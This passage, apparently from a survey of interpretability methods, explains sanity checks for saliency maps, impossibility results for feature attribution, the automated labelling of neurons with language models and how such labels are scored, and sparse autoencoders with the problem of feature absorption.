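- Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values as it passes back through the neurons, which makes the map look cleaner.
- Grad-CAM weights the channels of a late layer by their average effect on the class score and adds up their activations. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the one from guided backpropagation.

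The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights did, but the maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the bird in one photograph remained visible after several steps of randomisation, and the maps stayed similar if the researchers ignored whether a score was positive or negative. When they took the signs into account, the similarity vanished almost as soon as they had randomised the layers nearest the output.

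The bird remained visible because of the multiplication by the input. For a linear model and a black baseline, integrated gradients give each pixel a score equal to its weight times its brightness. If the weights are random, these scores form a noisy copy of the photograph. The effect is clearest with handwritten digits on a black background, because the background always scores zero and the digit stands out whatever the network has learned.

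The resemblance to edge detectors has a different cause. An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, without any model or training. Adebayo and colleagues traced the resemblance to the layout of the network, using a single layer of neurons that all apply the same weights to neighbouring pixels. A smaller version, with one row of pixels, works in the same way. Let each neuron double one pixel, subtract the pixel to its right and replace a negative result with zero, and let the output be the sum of all the neurons. Around a change in brightness, the gradients are:

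| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the flat areas, each pixel affects two active neurons, so its gradient is 2 − 1 = 1. The neuron at the edge computes 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, so it is inactive, which changes the gradients of the two pixels it covers. The map therefore marks the edge, even though the weights 2 and −1 are arbitrary and the network has learned nothing. Adebayo and his co-authors suggest only tentatively that the same explanation holds for deeper networks.

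Edges often coincide with the parts of a picture that people consider important, such as the outline of a bird. A viewer may therefore mistake an edge map for an explanation of the network's decision.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the test's result can reflect the task rather than the method. When a picture contains a single digit on an empty background, a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit. An untrained network may also respond mainly to the digit, because the picture contains nothing else. The two maps would then look alike even if the method works well.

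Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a correct saliency map would have to differ between an untrained network and a trained one. In one task, each picture put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object from one group and ignore the other. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs when the network was untrained, but only the espresso once it had learned the task. The plain gradient did the same. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that comparing maps from trained and untrained networks gives no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation.

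Yona and Greenfeld's examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what the network has learned. The examples are less reassuring for someone with an ordinary photograph of one bird, because the map of the bird would still look much the same for an untrained network. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method that ignores the model is useless for explaining it. They also compared only two methods.

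Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the use of the randomization test to rank methods. A map scores better the less it resembles the map from the untrained network, so a method that returned new random noise each time would score almost perfectly. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they score well. To remove this advantage, Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether the weights affect the map at all.

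They also argue that a faithful map should sometimes change little when a network's weights are randomised. If the early layers do not respond to the flat surface of a lake, later layers cannot recover it, so the lake should get a low score whether the later weights are trained or random. Some networks also have connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one layer in such a network, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should change little too. This argument is weaker when all the weights are random, because no learned layers remain, yet the maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed even then.

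The methods rank differently on a test that changes the picture instead of the network. Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions one after another and measured how quickly the network's confidence in its answer fell. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation both clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients on this measure. Several of these researchers had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the neurons of each layer in turn. But blurring removes edges, so a map that only marked edges might also do fairly well.

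Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer type of image network and found that the maps changed considerably. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because a map of random noise would also have changed.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Users often treat scores as predictions. If income gets a positive score in a loan decision, they expect a higher income to raise the chance of approval, and if a feature scores zero, they expect changing it to make no difference. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024) that neither inference is safe in general for a large class of methods.

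The theorem applies to methods that meet two conditions, completeness and linearity. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output (or average output) for the baseline. Linearity requires that, if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

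With a single feature, completeness is enough to cause the problem. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the feature's current value is 1. Any complete method must then give the feature a score equal to the output at 1 minus the output at 0, whatever the model does elsewhere:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| min(2*x*, 3 − 2*x*) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
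| min(2*x*, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(*x*, 1 − *x*) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

The method gives the feature a score of 1 in three of the models, but raising the feature slightly increases the output of one, decreases that of another and leaves the third unchanged. In the remaining model the score is 0, although the output changes. The problem extends to inputs with many features because linearity requires the method to treat each feature of an additive model separately.

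The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. It further assumes that the possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces, like those in the table, which ordinary networks can easily represent.

A user may have to decide from the scores whether raising a feature will raise or lower the output. The user has one worst-case success rate over all models in which the output rises, and another over all models in which it falls. By the theorem, these two rates add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin already gives a total of 1 (0.5 + 0.5), as does always answering "it rises" (1 + 0), so no way of reading the scores has a better worst-case guarantee than ignoring them.

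Like the theorem on feature visualisation, this is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They changed one feature at a time and compared the results with predictions based on the scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient and two related methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

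The result for images is less damaging than it sounds, because each feature was a single pixel and people who look at a saliency map judge whole regions. A map could be useless for individual pixels but still mark the right region. The result for tables is more worrying, because people do draw conclusions about single features. In a clinical-trial analysis that Bilodeau and his co-authors cite, for example, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the outcome.

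The theorem leaves several options open. Most of these methods identify the behaviour of a linear model correctly. The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. For the four models in the table it would be 1, −2, 0 and −1, which distinguishes them all. For larger changes, the user can test reliance directly by changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature, and the user wants to know whether changes of up to 5% in one feature can move the output by 1%. By the researchers' formula, five random trials detect such an effect at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so testing ten takes about 20,000.

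A more recent preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), claims that no full ranking of correlated features can be both faithful to each model and stable across equally good models. If one network recognises cats by their outline and an equally accurate one recognises them by their fur, a faithful ranking has to differ between the two. This makes the ranking a poor guide to cats themselves, but the instability doesn't matter if the user wants to know about one particular network.

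### Finding a fault nobody has named

Saliency maps have exposed real faults. In the most famous case, they showed that an image classifier, which was not a neural network, recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs. In such cases, the person looking at the map could see what the classifier was using and knew that it should not matter. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether maps also help people who do not know what to look for.

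Researchers planted a false clue in the training pictures of one class. In X-rays of hands, for example, they added a hospital tag to every picture of a child who had not reached puberty. Other clues were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They counted a network as flawed if adding the clue to other pictures switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

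When a picture contained the tag, the maps of the flawed networks did highlight it. But so did the maps of sound networks that ignored the tag. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For networks that identify dog breeds, the results were:

| Method | Flawed network | Sound network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
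| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

A viewer could hardly tell from these maps whether the network relied on the tag. The difference was larger for the hand X-rays, where integrated gradients scored 0.67 for the flawed network and 0.46 for the one without the flaw. None of the methods worked reliably for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

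Someone who does not suspect a tag may inspect only pictures without one. On hand X-rays without a tag, the maps of flawed and sound networks had a similarity of 0.75 for guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other methods. By the researchers' rule of thumb, the lower figures are only weak similarity, so those maps did differ. But two noisy maps can differ for reasons unrelated to the tag, and a user normally has no sound network to compare with.

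In the final experiment, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some learned in advance that the network might rely on a false clue. The only saliency maps they saw were from SmoothGrad. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly an output depends on a concept that the user has chosen beforehand. The median ratings were:

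| Participants saw | Sound network, no warning | Flawed network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Flawed network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV results | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led people to clearly reject the flawed network. With one, only the people who saw TCAV results rejected it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations are ineffective against unknown clues. The ratings support a slightly milder conclusion for SmoothGrad, since people who saw its maps rated the flawed network one point lower than the sound one. That difference would make them hesitate to use the flawed network but probably wouldn't stop them.

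*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a measure that applies to every type of explanation and argues that some types may reveal unknown false clues. But a measurable difference between explanations helps users only if they can notice it and work out its cause.

Several studies from 2026 showed people maps but tested only whether the maps were plausible to them, which is easier than testing whether the maps were faithful to the network. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave them enough information to understand a decision, and whether they trusted it. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) had people mark the regions of an artwork they considered relevant to a phrase such as "Virgin Mary", then rank seven kinds of map. If a network recognised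 the Virgin Mary by a gold background, a faithful map would highlight the gold, and participants would probably rank it low.

In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants had to name an object from a heatmap and a picture with everything outside the highlighted region masked. A correct answer can show that the region contains enough for a person to recognise the object, but the network may have used something else in that region. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) gave its 200 participants a harder task. They saw maps for pictures with at least two objects and had to guess which object, if any, the researchers had named to the model. A map that only traced edges would not help them, so a correct guess shows that the map depends on the model's task, though not that the model relied on the highlighted pixels.

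### Where, what and why

Even a map that passes every test shows only the location of what mattered. Suppose a reliable map of a cat photograph highlights the ears. Those pixels carry the ears' pointed outline, fur, colour and contrast with the wall behind them. In the invented unit, outline and fur had separate numbers, so attribution could score them separately. A photograph has only pixels, so viewers have to decide which property of the highlighted ones to name, and they will see the one they already believe networks recognise, such as shape or texture.

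Viewers also have to infer why a region is highlighted. In one example from Sundararajan and his co-authors, integrated gradients highlight parts of a leaf as well as the cabbage butterfly sitting on it. The network may have learned that these butterflies often sit on leaves, which would help it in the wild but would be a fault if it then failed to recognise one on a stone wall. The highlighting could also be an artefact of the method. The researchers turned to mathematical properties because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the attribution method.

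Some newer methods try to supply the missing description by attaching a concept to each region. *ConEx* (2026) tested whether people understand these concepts by showing 58 participants a picture with one concept highlighted and having them choose the matching explanation from five candidates. It also asked them to describe each recognisable concept in one or two words. If they all write "ear", they agree about what is in the picture, but this doesn't show whether the network relies on the ear's outline or its fur. Testing that would require pictures that have one without the other.

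## Putting a unit's behaviour into words

A label such as "dog" or "fur texture" is easier to store and search than a page of images. It is also a stronger claim, because it covers inputs that nobody has looked at. At one minute per neuron, labelling the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL by hand would take one person 640 eight-hour days, so researchers have automated the work.

### Matching units to a list of concepts

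David Bau and colleagues introduced an early automatic method, Network Dissection, in 2017. It relies on Broden, a collection of images with annotations that record which pixels show a dog, a lamp or some other concept. For each unit, a program finds the region of every image where the unit is strongly active and compares it with the region annotated for each concept. The measure is intersection over union (IoU):

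IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region

Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, the annotation "dog" covers 80 pixels, and 60 pixels belong to both. The intersection over union (IoU) is then 60 / (100 + 80 − 60) = 0.5. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label.

The label has to come from the list, which contains about 1,200 concepts in the version used by *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*. If the list includes "cat" and "car" but not "pointed outline", the best label for a unit that responds to pointed outlines may be "cat". A later extension combines concepts into expressions such as "cat or car". That label would fit more of the activations but still miss what cats and cars have in common.

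### One language model explains another

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) did without a fixed list in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. This is the project behind the 1.7% figure for GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a label for every neuron, and the researchers tested each label by using it to make predictions. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the steps:

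1. A program runs 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and picks the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. GPT-4 reads these texts, with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short label.
3. GPT-4, now acting as a simulator, reads only the label and some texts, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
4. The program computes the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the label's score.

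A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means that there is no linear relation. An example from EleutherAI, a research group, shows how a label that is too broad can still do well. A unit responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but its label is "the word 'stop'":

| | Don't | stop | at | the | bus | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
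| Real activation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from the label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One of the two predicted activations is wrong, yet the correlation is 0.63. Without the last two words it would be 1.

Bills and his co-authors also proposed a score that takes account of the model's output. They replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much GPT-2 XL's predictions changed:

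score = 1 − (change with the predicted activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

If using the average changes the output by 0.10 and using the predictions changes it by 0.04, the score is 0.6. This test takes a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly relied on the correlation, which they found a reasonable substitute.

More than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of labels scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. In one layer the researchers studied closely, the average score was 0.147. GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did, and scores fell sharply when the model being explained was larger. The researchers also adjusted directions in that layer until labels predicted them well, which raised the average to 0.718. But this search fits the direction to the label,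 so a high score doesn't show that the model uses the direction.

Later labellers can run experiments. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a 2024 system that generates and edits images to test possible labels for a neuron before choosing one. On artificial neurons whose meaning the researchers knew, judges clearly preferred MAIA's labels to those of an earlier one-step method, and slightly preferred them to labels written by people.

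Some recent scores are much higher than those for GPT-2 XL. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read labels for features that a sparse autoencoder had found in a medical search model, and judged whether each feature would activate on a given passage. Their averaged judgements had a correlation of 0.81 with the real activations and were right for 27 of 30 passages. However, the researchers had drawn the 30 features from the 60 with the highest scores, and half of the passages activated the feature being judged, which made the task much easier than predicting rare activations in ordinary text.

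### When "dog" means "poodle"

Suppose a collection of 10,000 images contains 100 dogs, 10 of them poodles, and a unit outputs 1 for every poodle and 0 for everything else. Its top ten examples all show dogs, so a labeller might well write "dog". Anyone who checks this label against those examples will find that it fits all ten, even though the unit outputs 0 for the other 90 dogs in the collection.

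A label can cover too much or too little, and researchers measure the two errors separately. Precision is the share of the described inputs that activate the unit. Recall is the share of the activating inputs that the label describes. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only if both are high. If the collection has 1,000 animals and four of the poodles are white, the scores are:

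| Label | Images described | Of these, active | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Dog | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Poodle | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| White poodle | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.57 |

A simulation score may not reveal that "dog" is too broad. According to Huang and colleagues, OpenAI computed its scores on ten texts per neuron, five from the top examples and five drawn at random. If ten of these images were chosen the same way, there would be a 96% chance that the five random ones included no dogs except poodles. In that case, "dog" would predict all ten activations correctly and have a correlation of 1, although its correlation over the whole collection would be 0.31.

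A wrong label can have perfect precision and recall. In the collection of furry cats and snails, "fur" scores 1 on both, even though the unit responds to pointed outlines. Šekrst and Geld point out that simulation scores have the same weakness.

### Labels on trial

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's most successful labels on new sentences, using a random sample of 300 labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. The researchers also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label described them.

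Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real labels did contain information. But a neuron labelled "days of the week" that responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence did not respond to "Thursday" in another. Within the sample, higher simulation scores did not go with higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1), which is partly to be expected because all the simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1. The test was also strict, because it counted any activation above zero, including faint ones that GPT-4 had not tried to describe. This could explain some of the low recall, but not the neuron's failure to respond to "Thursday".

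To test whether the model used the information, the researchers copied activations from one sentence to another. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a neuron carries the year, copying its activation from this sentence into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They ran such tests on numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, changing many neurons at once.

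Neurons chosen by their labels were mostly no more effective than random ones, except for numbers. Neurons chosen by measuring their activations on the relevant words did much better. In the first layer, the 20% with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect. So the model had groups of neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the labels were a poor way to find them. The researchers found no task where changing a single neuron was enough.

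### Testing the scores

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that almost all methods of scoring labels compare the unit's activation on each input with whether the label describes that input. The methods differ in the formula they use to calculate the score. For example, perhaps the most common check, showing people the inputs that most activate the unit and asking whether the label fits, measures only recall.

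They devised two sanity checks, each of which spoils a good label to see whether the score drops. The missing-labels test randomly removes the label from about half of the inputs it describes. For the poodle unit, "poodle" would then cover only five of the ten poodles, so recall would fall to 0.5 while precision stayed at 1. The extra-labels test adds the label to about as many random inputs as it already describes. It would then cover ten poodles and ten other images, so precision would fall to 0.5 while recall stayed at 1.

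The researchers applied 18 measures to units in image and language models. The table gives the share of units for which the score fell by a small but noticeable amount:

| Measure | Labels missing | Labels added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fails |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fails |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | Fails |
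| Correlation on all inputs | 99% | 100% | Passes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Passes |

Two other measures, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve, also passed. A popular related measure, the area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms (AUC), failed.

Most failures arise because units are rarely active. Accuracy, the share of inputs predicted correctly, is an extreme case. "Dog" is wrong for only 90 of the 10,000 images, so its accuracy for the poodle unit is 99.1%. "Unicorn" describes none of the images but is wrong only for the ten poodles, so its accuracy is 99.9%.

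The researchers stress that passing both checks is a minimum requirement. They therefore also tested the measures on units whose meaning they knew, such as the outputs of image classifiers, to see how reliably each measure ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation on all inputs scored 0.88 and correlation on top and random inputs scored 0.66, where 1 is perfect. However, the better measure takes more work, because someone has to check whether the label applies to each input, including the thousands to which the unit doesn't respond.

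A sound formula can still produce a misleading score if the test items reveal the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined tests stored by Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels for sparse-autoencoder features. In one test, a language model reads a label and a short text with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. The software cuts each activating text to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so that activation usually falls on the ninth token.

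Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on activating and non-activating texts, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. With marks at random positions in the non-activating texts, the rule still scored 0.880 but no longer clearly beat the language models. OpenAI's data contained a similar clue, because the files list the top examples first. A rule that predicted activity only in the first five texts reached a correlation of 0.227 on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions.

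None of this shows that the language models exploited the clues, and Chen saw no sign of it in the few items that could have revealed it. But a score means little until researchers know how well someone could do without the label. On ordinary text without the positional clue, another model's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the activations when it read the right labels and at 0.013 when the labels were shuffled. The labels helped, but they left most of the variation in activation unexplained.

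### Treating a label as a hypothesis

If a label is a hypothesis, it should be tested on inputs that did not suggest it. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* includes this test in its labelling procedure. The procedure groups the image patches that most excite a neuron by visual similarity and uses CLIP to propose concepts for each group. An image generator then makes pictures of each concept. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that excite the neuron as strongly as the top 1% of ordinary photographs do. For one neuron, the procedure proposed both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rates were 26% and 98%, so the researchers rejected the first label.

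In ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86%, compared with 58% for the earlier method CLIP-Dissect. The gap overstates how much the labels improved, because the procedure discards labels with below-average rates and then recomputes the average. Without the verification step, the average was 73%. The rate also measures only precision, since every picture shows the concept in the label. For the poodle unit, the label "white poodle" would score 100% despite being too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues give the same warning about tests that rely on generated inputs in general.

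Pictures made from a label can also contain things that usually appear with the concept. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, address this with pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. If the editing changed nothing else, any difference in a unit's activation between the two images must be due to that attribute.

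*Calibrated concept profiles* starts from a concept and measures how strongly each neuron responds to it. One of its concepts is the "for" loop, an instruction in the programming language Python that repeats a step. The experiment uses prompts with such loops and prompts in which "for" has another role, for instance in a comment. Everything else in the prompts varies at the rates found in public code. A neuron's response is roughly

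(average activation for loops − average for other uses of "for") / the neuron's usual spread on ordinary code.

If the averages are 1.8 and 0.8 and the spread is 0.5, the response is 2. This number can be compared between neurons, unlike the description "detects loops".

The method draws the prompts twice to measure how much the responses change by chance. It then runs nine checks, two of which can rule out any further use. One of these two shuffles the two kinds of prompt, and the other compares two halves of the same kind. In a language model trained on code, the real responses were typically more than ten times as large as almost anything these two checks produced. The two draws agreed almost perfectly in the trained model (0.98, where 1 is perfect) and fairly well in an untrained network with random weights (0.71), so some of the consistency comes from the prompts and the layout of the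 network rather than from anything it has learned.

A further experiment switched off the 5% of neurons with the largest responses to a concept. For 14 of 16 concepts, this harmed the model's predictions more than switching off an equal number of random neurons, so the chosen neurons did affect the output. A short label such as "for" would hide the difference between the word's two grammatical roles in Python, in loops and in a compact way of building lists. Only about a quarter of the neurons were the same for the two roles, compared with 87% for two samples of loop prompts.

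These numbers are precise, but each applies only to a stated kind of input, because changing the mix of prompts altered the responses more than twice as much as drawing new prompts from the same mix. The method has been tried on one model, and it can measure only concepts that somebody has already named.

### What the words add

Even a well-tested label may be unclear. Huang and colleagues quote one, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and ask whether it includes question marks. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to", which doesn't specify what counts as related. A label's precision depends on how the reader answers such questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for labels, though a program that lists the words for pizza is harder to write than the label "pizza".

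Labels can also contain details that the evidence does not support. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) checked labels for features of a model that predicts protein structure. Each label named a type of amino acid and the surroundings in which the feature responded to it, and the researchers scored the two parts separately. The part about the surroundings failed in five cases, although two of those had too few examples to be sure. A single score for the whole label could have hidden these failures.

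Labels that use words for human conduct can imply more than a unit's top examples show. Suppose those examples are Bible verses and sermons, and someone labels the unit "righteousness". The word suggests moral approval, but the unit may respond only to old-fashioned English. Testing it on an old recipe and a sermon in modern slang would help to separate these readings. "Deception" is a riskier label, because it ordinarily implies an intent to make someone believe something false. A unit whose top examples are stories about swindlers may respond to the topic, to the vocabulary of crime, or to something that happens when the model gives a false answer. Only the last of these would make the unit useful as a lie detector, and the stories cannot show which is right. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, draws a similar distinction for sentiment. A feature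 may predict the sentiment of a text, let researchers steer the sentiment of the output, or contribute to the model's own judgement of sentiment, and each claim needs a different test.

Avoiding words like "deception" altogether would also be a mistake. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report the concern that human terms exaggerate what these systems can do, and they advise researchers to choose their language carefully. But they also argue that it is premature to rule out human-like capacities. If a unit turned out to track the model's own false statements, "deception" might be a reasonable label, though researchers would still have to explain which part of the word's ordinary meaning they had confirmed.

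The best argument for rough labels is that they give people somewhere to start. A researcher can't read the top examples of 307,200 neurons, but can search their labels for "Canada" and then test the fifty neurons that come up. If a label turns out to be wrong, the researcher loses only the time spent testing it. Huang and colleagues, despite their results, accept that the labels can be useful for exploring hypotheses.

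A search can also return far too many features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined a large public set of labels written by human experts and found that 82.1% of the features were in a "collision", where one description fits several features. It proposes scoring labels by how well they distinguish a feature from others, which would favour "poodle" over "dog" if the model also had a unit for terriers.

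The more serious mistake is a label that omits what the unit responds to, because the search will not return that unit and nobody will test it. If a unit that tracks the model's false statements is labelled "formal prose", a search for "deception" will miss it. An empty result is therefore no evidence that the model lacks such a unit.

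## Features learned by sparse autoencoders

Most of GPT-4's labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL scored poorly, possibly because neurons are the wrong things to label. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a short label may not fit any single neuron, and researchers should label directions in activation space instead.

Choosing which directions to study is difficult because there are infinitely many, and a clear pattern in the examples that activate a direction most strongly does not show that it is the right one to choose. Random directions in BERT had clear patterns as often as neurons did. Sparse autoencoders instead search for a set of directions such that each of the model's activations can be rebuilt from only a few of them.

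### Rebuilding activations from a few features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes the activations of one layer of the model, a list of numbers *x*. It first computes

*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in *f* is the activation of one learned feature. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original list:

*x̂* = *Vf* + *c*.

Each column of *V* is a direction, and *f* specifies how much of each direction to add. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *V* and *c* to make this loss as small as possible on average:

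loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁.

The first term of the loss is the squared difference between the original and the copy, so it penalizes inaccurate copies. The second is the sum of the features' activations, so it penalizes using many features or using them strongly. The number λ sets how much accuracy is traded for smaller activations. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the *k* largest activations. The loss doesn't depend on what the features mean, so people still have to work out what each feature responds to by looking at the examples that activate it most.

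There are usually many more features than neurons. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 features for a layer of 2,304 numbers in the language model Gemma 2 2B, with 80 to 320 features active at a time.

The invented network with two neurons, A and B, shows what the penalty does. One autoencoder could have two features that copy the neurons, and another could have three, for cat, book and car. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but the penalty differs:

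| Picture contains | A | B | Total activation with two features | Total activation with three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A book | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A car | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |

The last number is 1.41 because many autoencoders keep every direction at length 1. Without this constraint, training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. The combination of A and B has length √2, so the car feature needs an activation of about 1.41. This is less than 2, so the autoencoder with a car feature has a lower penalty, even though no neuron in the network responds only to cars.

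The penalty would favour the same three features if the network had no representation of cars and its pictures often showed a cat beside a book. The activations would be identical, so the autoencoder would learn a feature for "cat with a book" even if the network always treated the two separately. The feature's top examples would all show cats with books, and its label would describe them correctly, but the feature would exist only because it reduced the autoencoder's penalty.

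In 2023 Anthropic and another group trained sparse autoencoders on small language models and found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, among others. In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held this feature's activation at a high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

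### The feature that missed "short"

The sparsity penalty can also hide a property that the model represents. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested features on the first letters of words, where the right answers are known. In a sparse autoencoder that Google DeepMind had published for Gemma 2 2B, one feature seemed to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short". Instead, a different feature activated, one that responded to variants of that word.

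Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and trace it to the penalty. Let *s* be the model's direction for "starts with S" and *h* its direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Leaving other properties aside, the model's activations are *s* for "snake" and *s* + *h* for "short". Two autoencoders can rebuild both words perfectly:

| | Separate features | Absorption |
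|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "starts with S" feature | *s* | *s* |
| Direction of the "short" feature | *h* | *s* + *h* |
| Activations on "snake" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Total for "snake" | 1 | 1 |
| Total for "short" | 2 | 1 |

With absorption, the "starts with S" feature subtracts the "short" part of the activations from the S part, so its activation on "short" is 1 − 1 = 0. Suppose 1% of tokens are "short" and another 9% are other words that start with S. The average total feature activation per token is then 0.01 × 2 + 0.09 = 0.11 with separate features and 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 with absorption. If the autoencoder has to keep its directions at length 1, the total on "short" with absorption is 1.41 instead of 1, which is still less than the 2 with separate features. By the same arithmetic, a "starts with L" feature would not activate on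 "lion" if the autoencoder had a feature for lions.

Chanin and his co-authors confirmed the cause in a small simulation with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. A weaker form appeared even when the two occurred together only 95% of the time.

Two experiments on Gemma checked whether the "short" feature had taken over the information about the first letter. Switching this feature off affected the model's preference for S far more than switching off any other feature. After the part of its direction that pointed towards "starts with S" was removed, switching it off had no significant effect.

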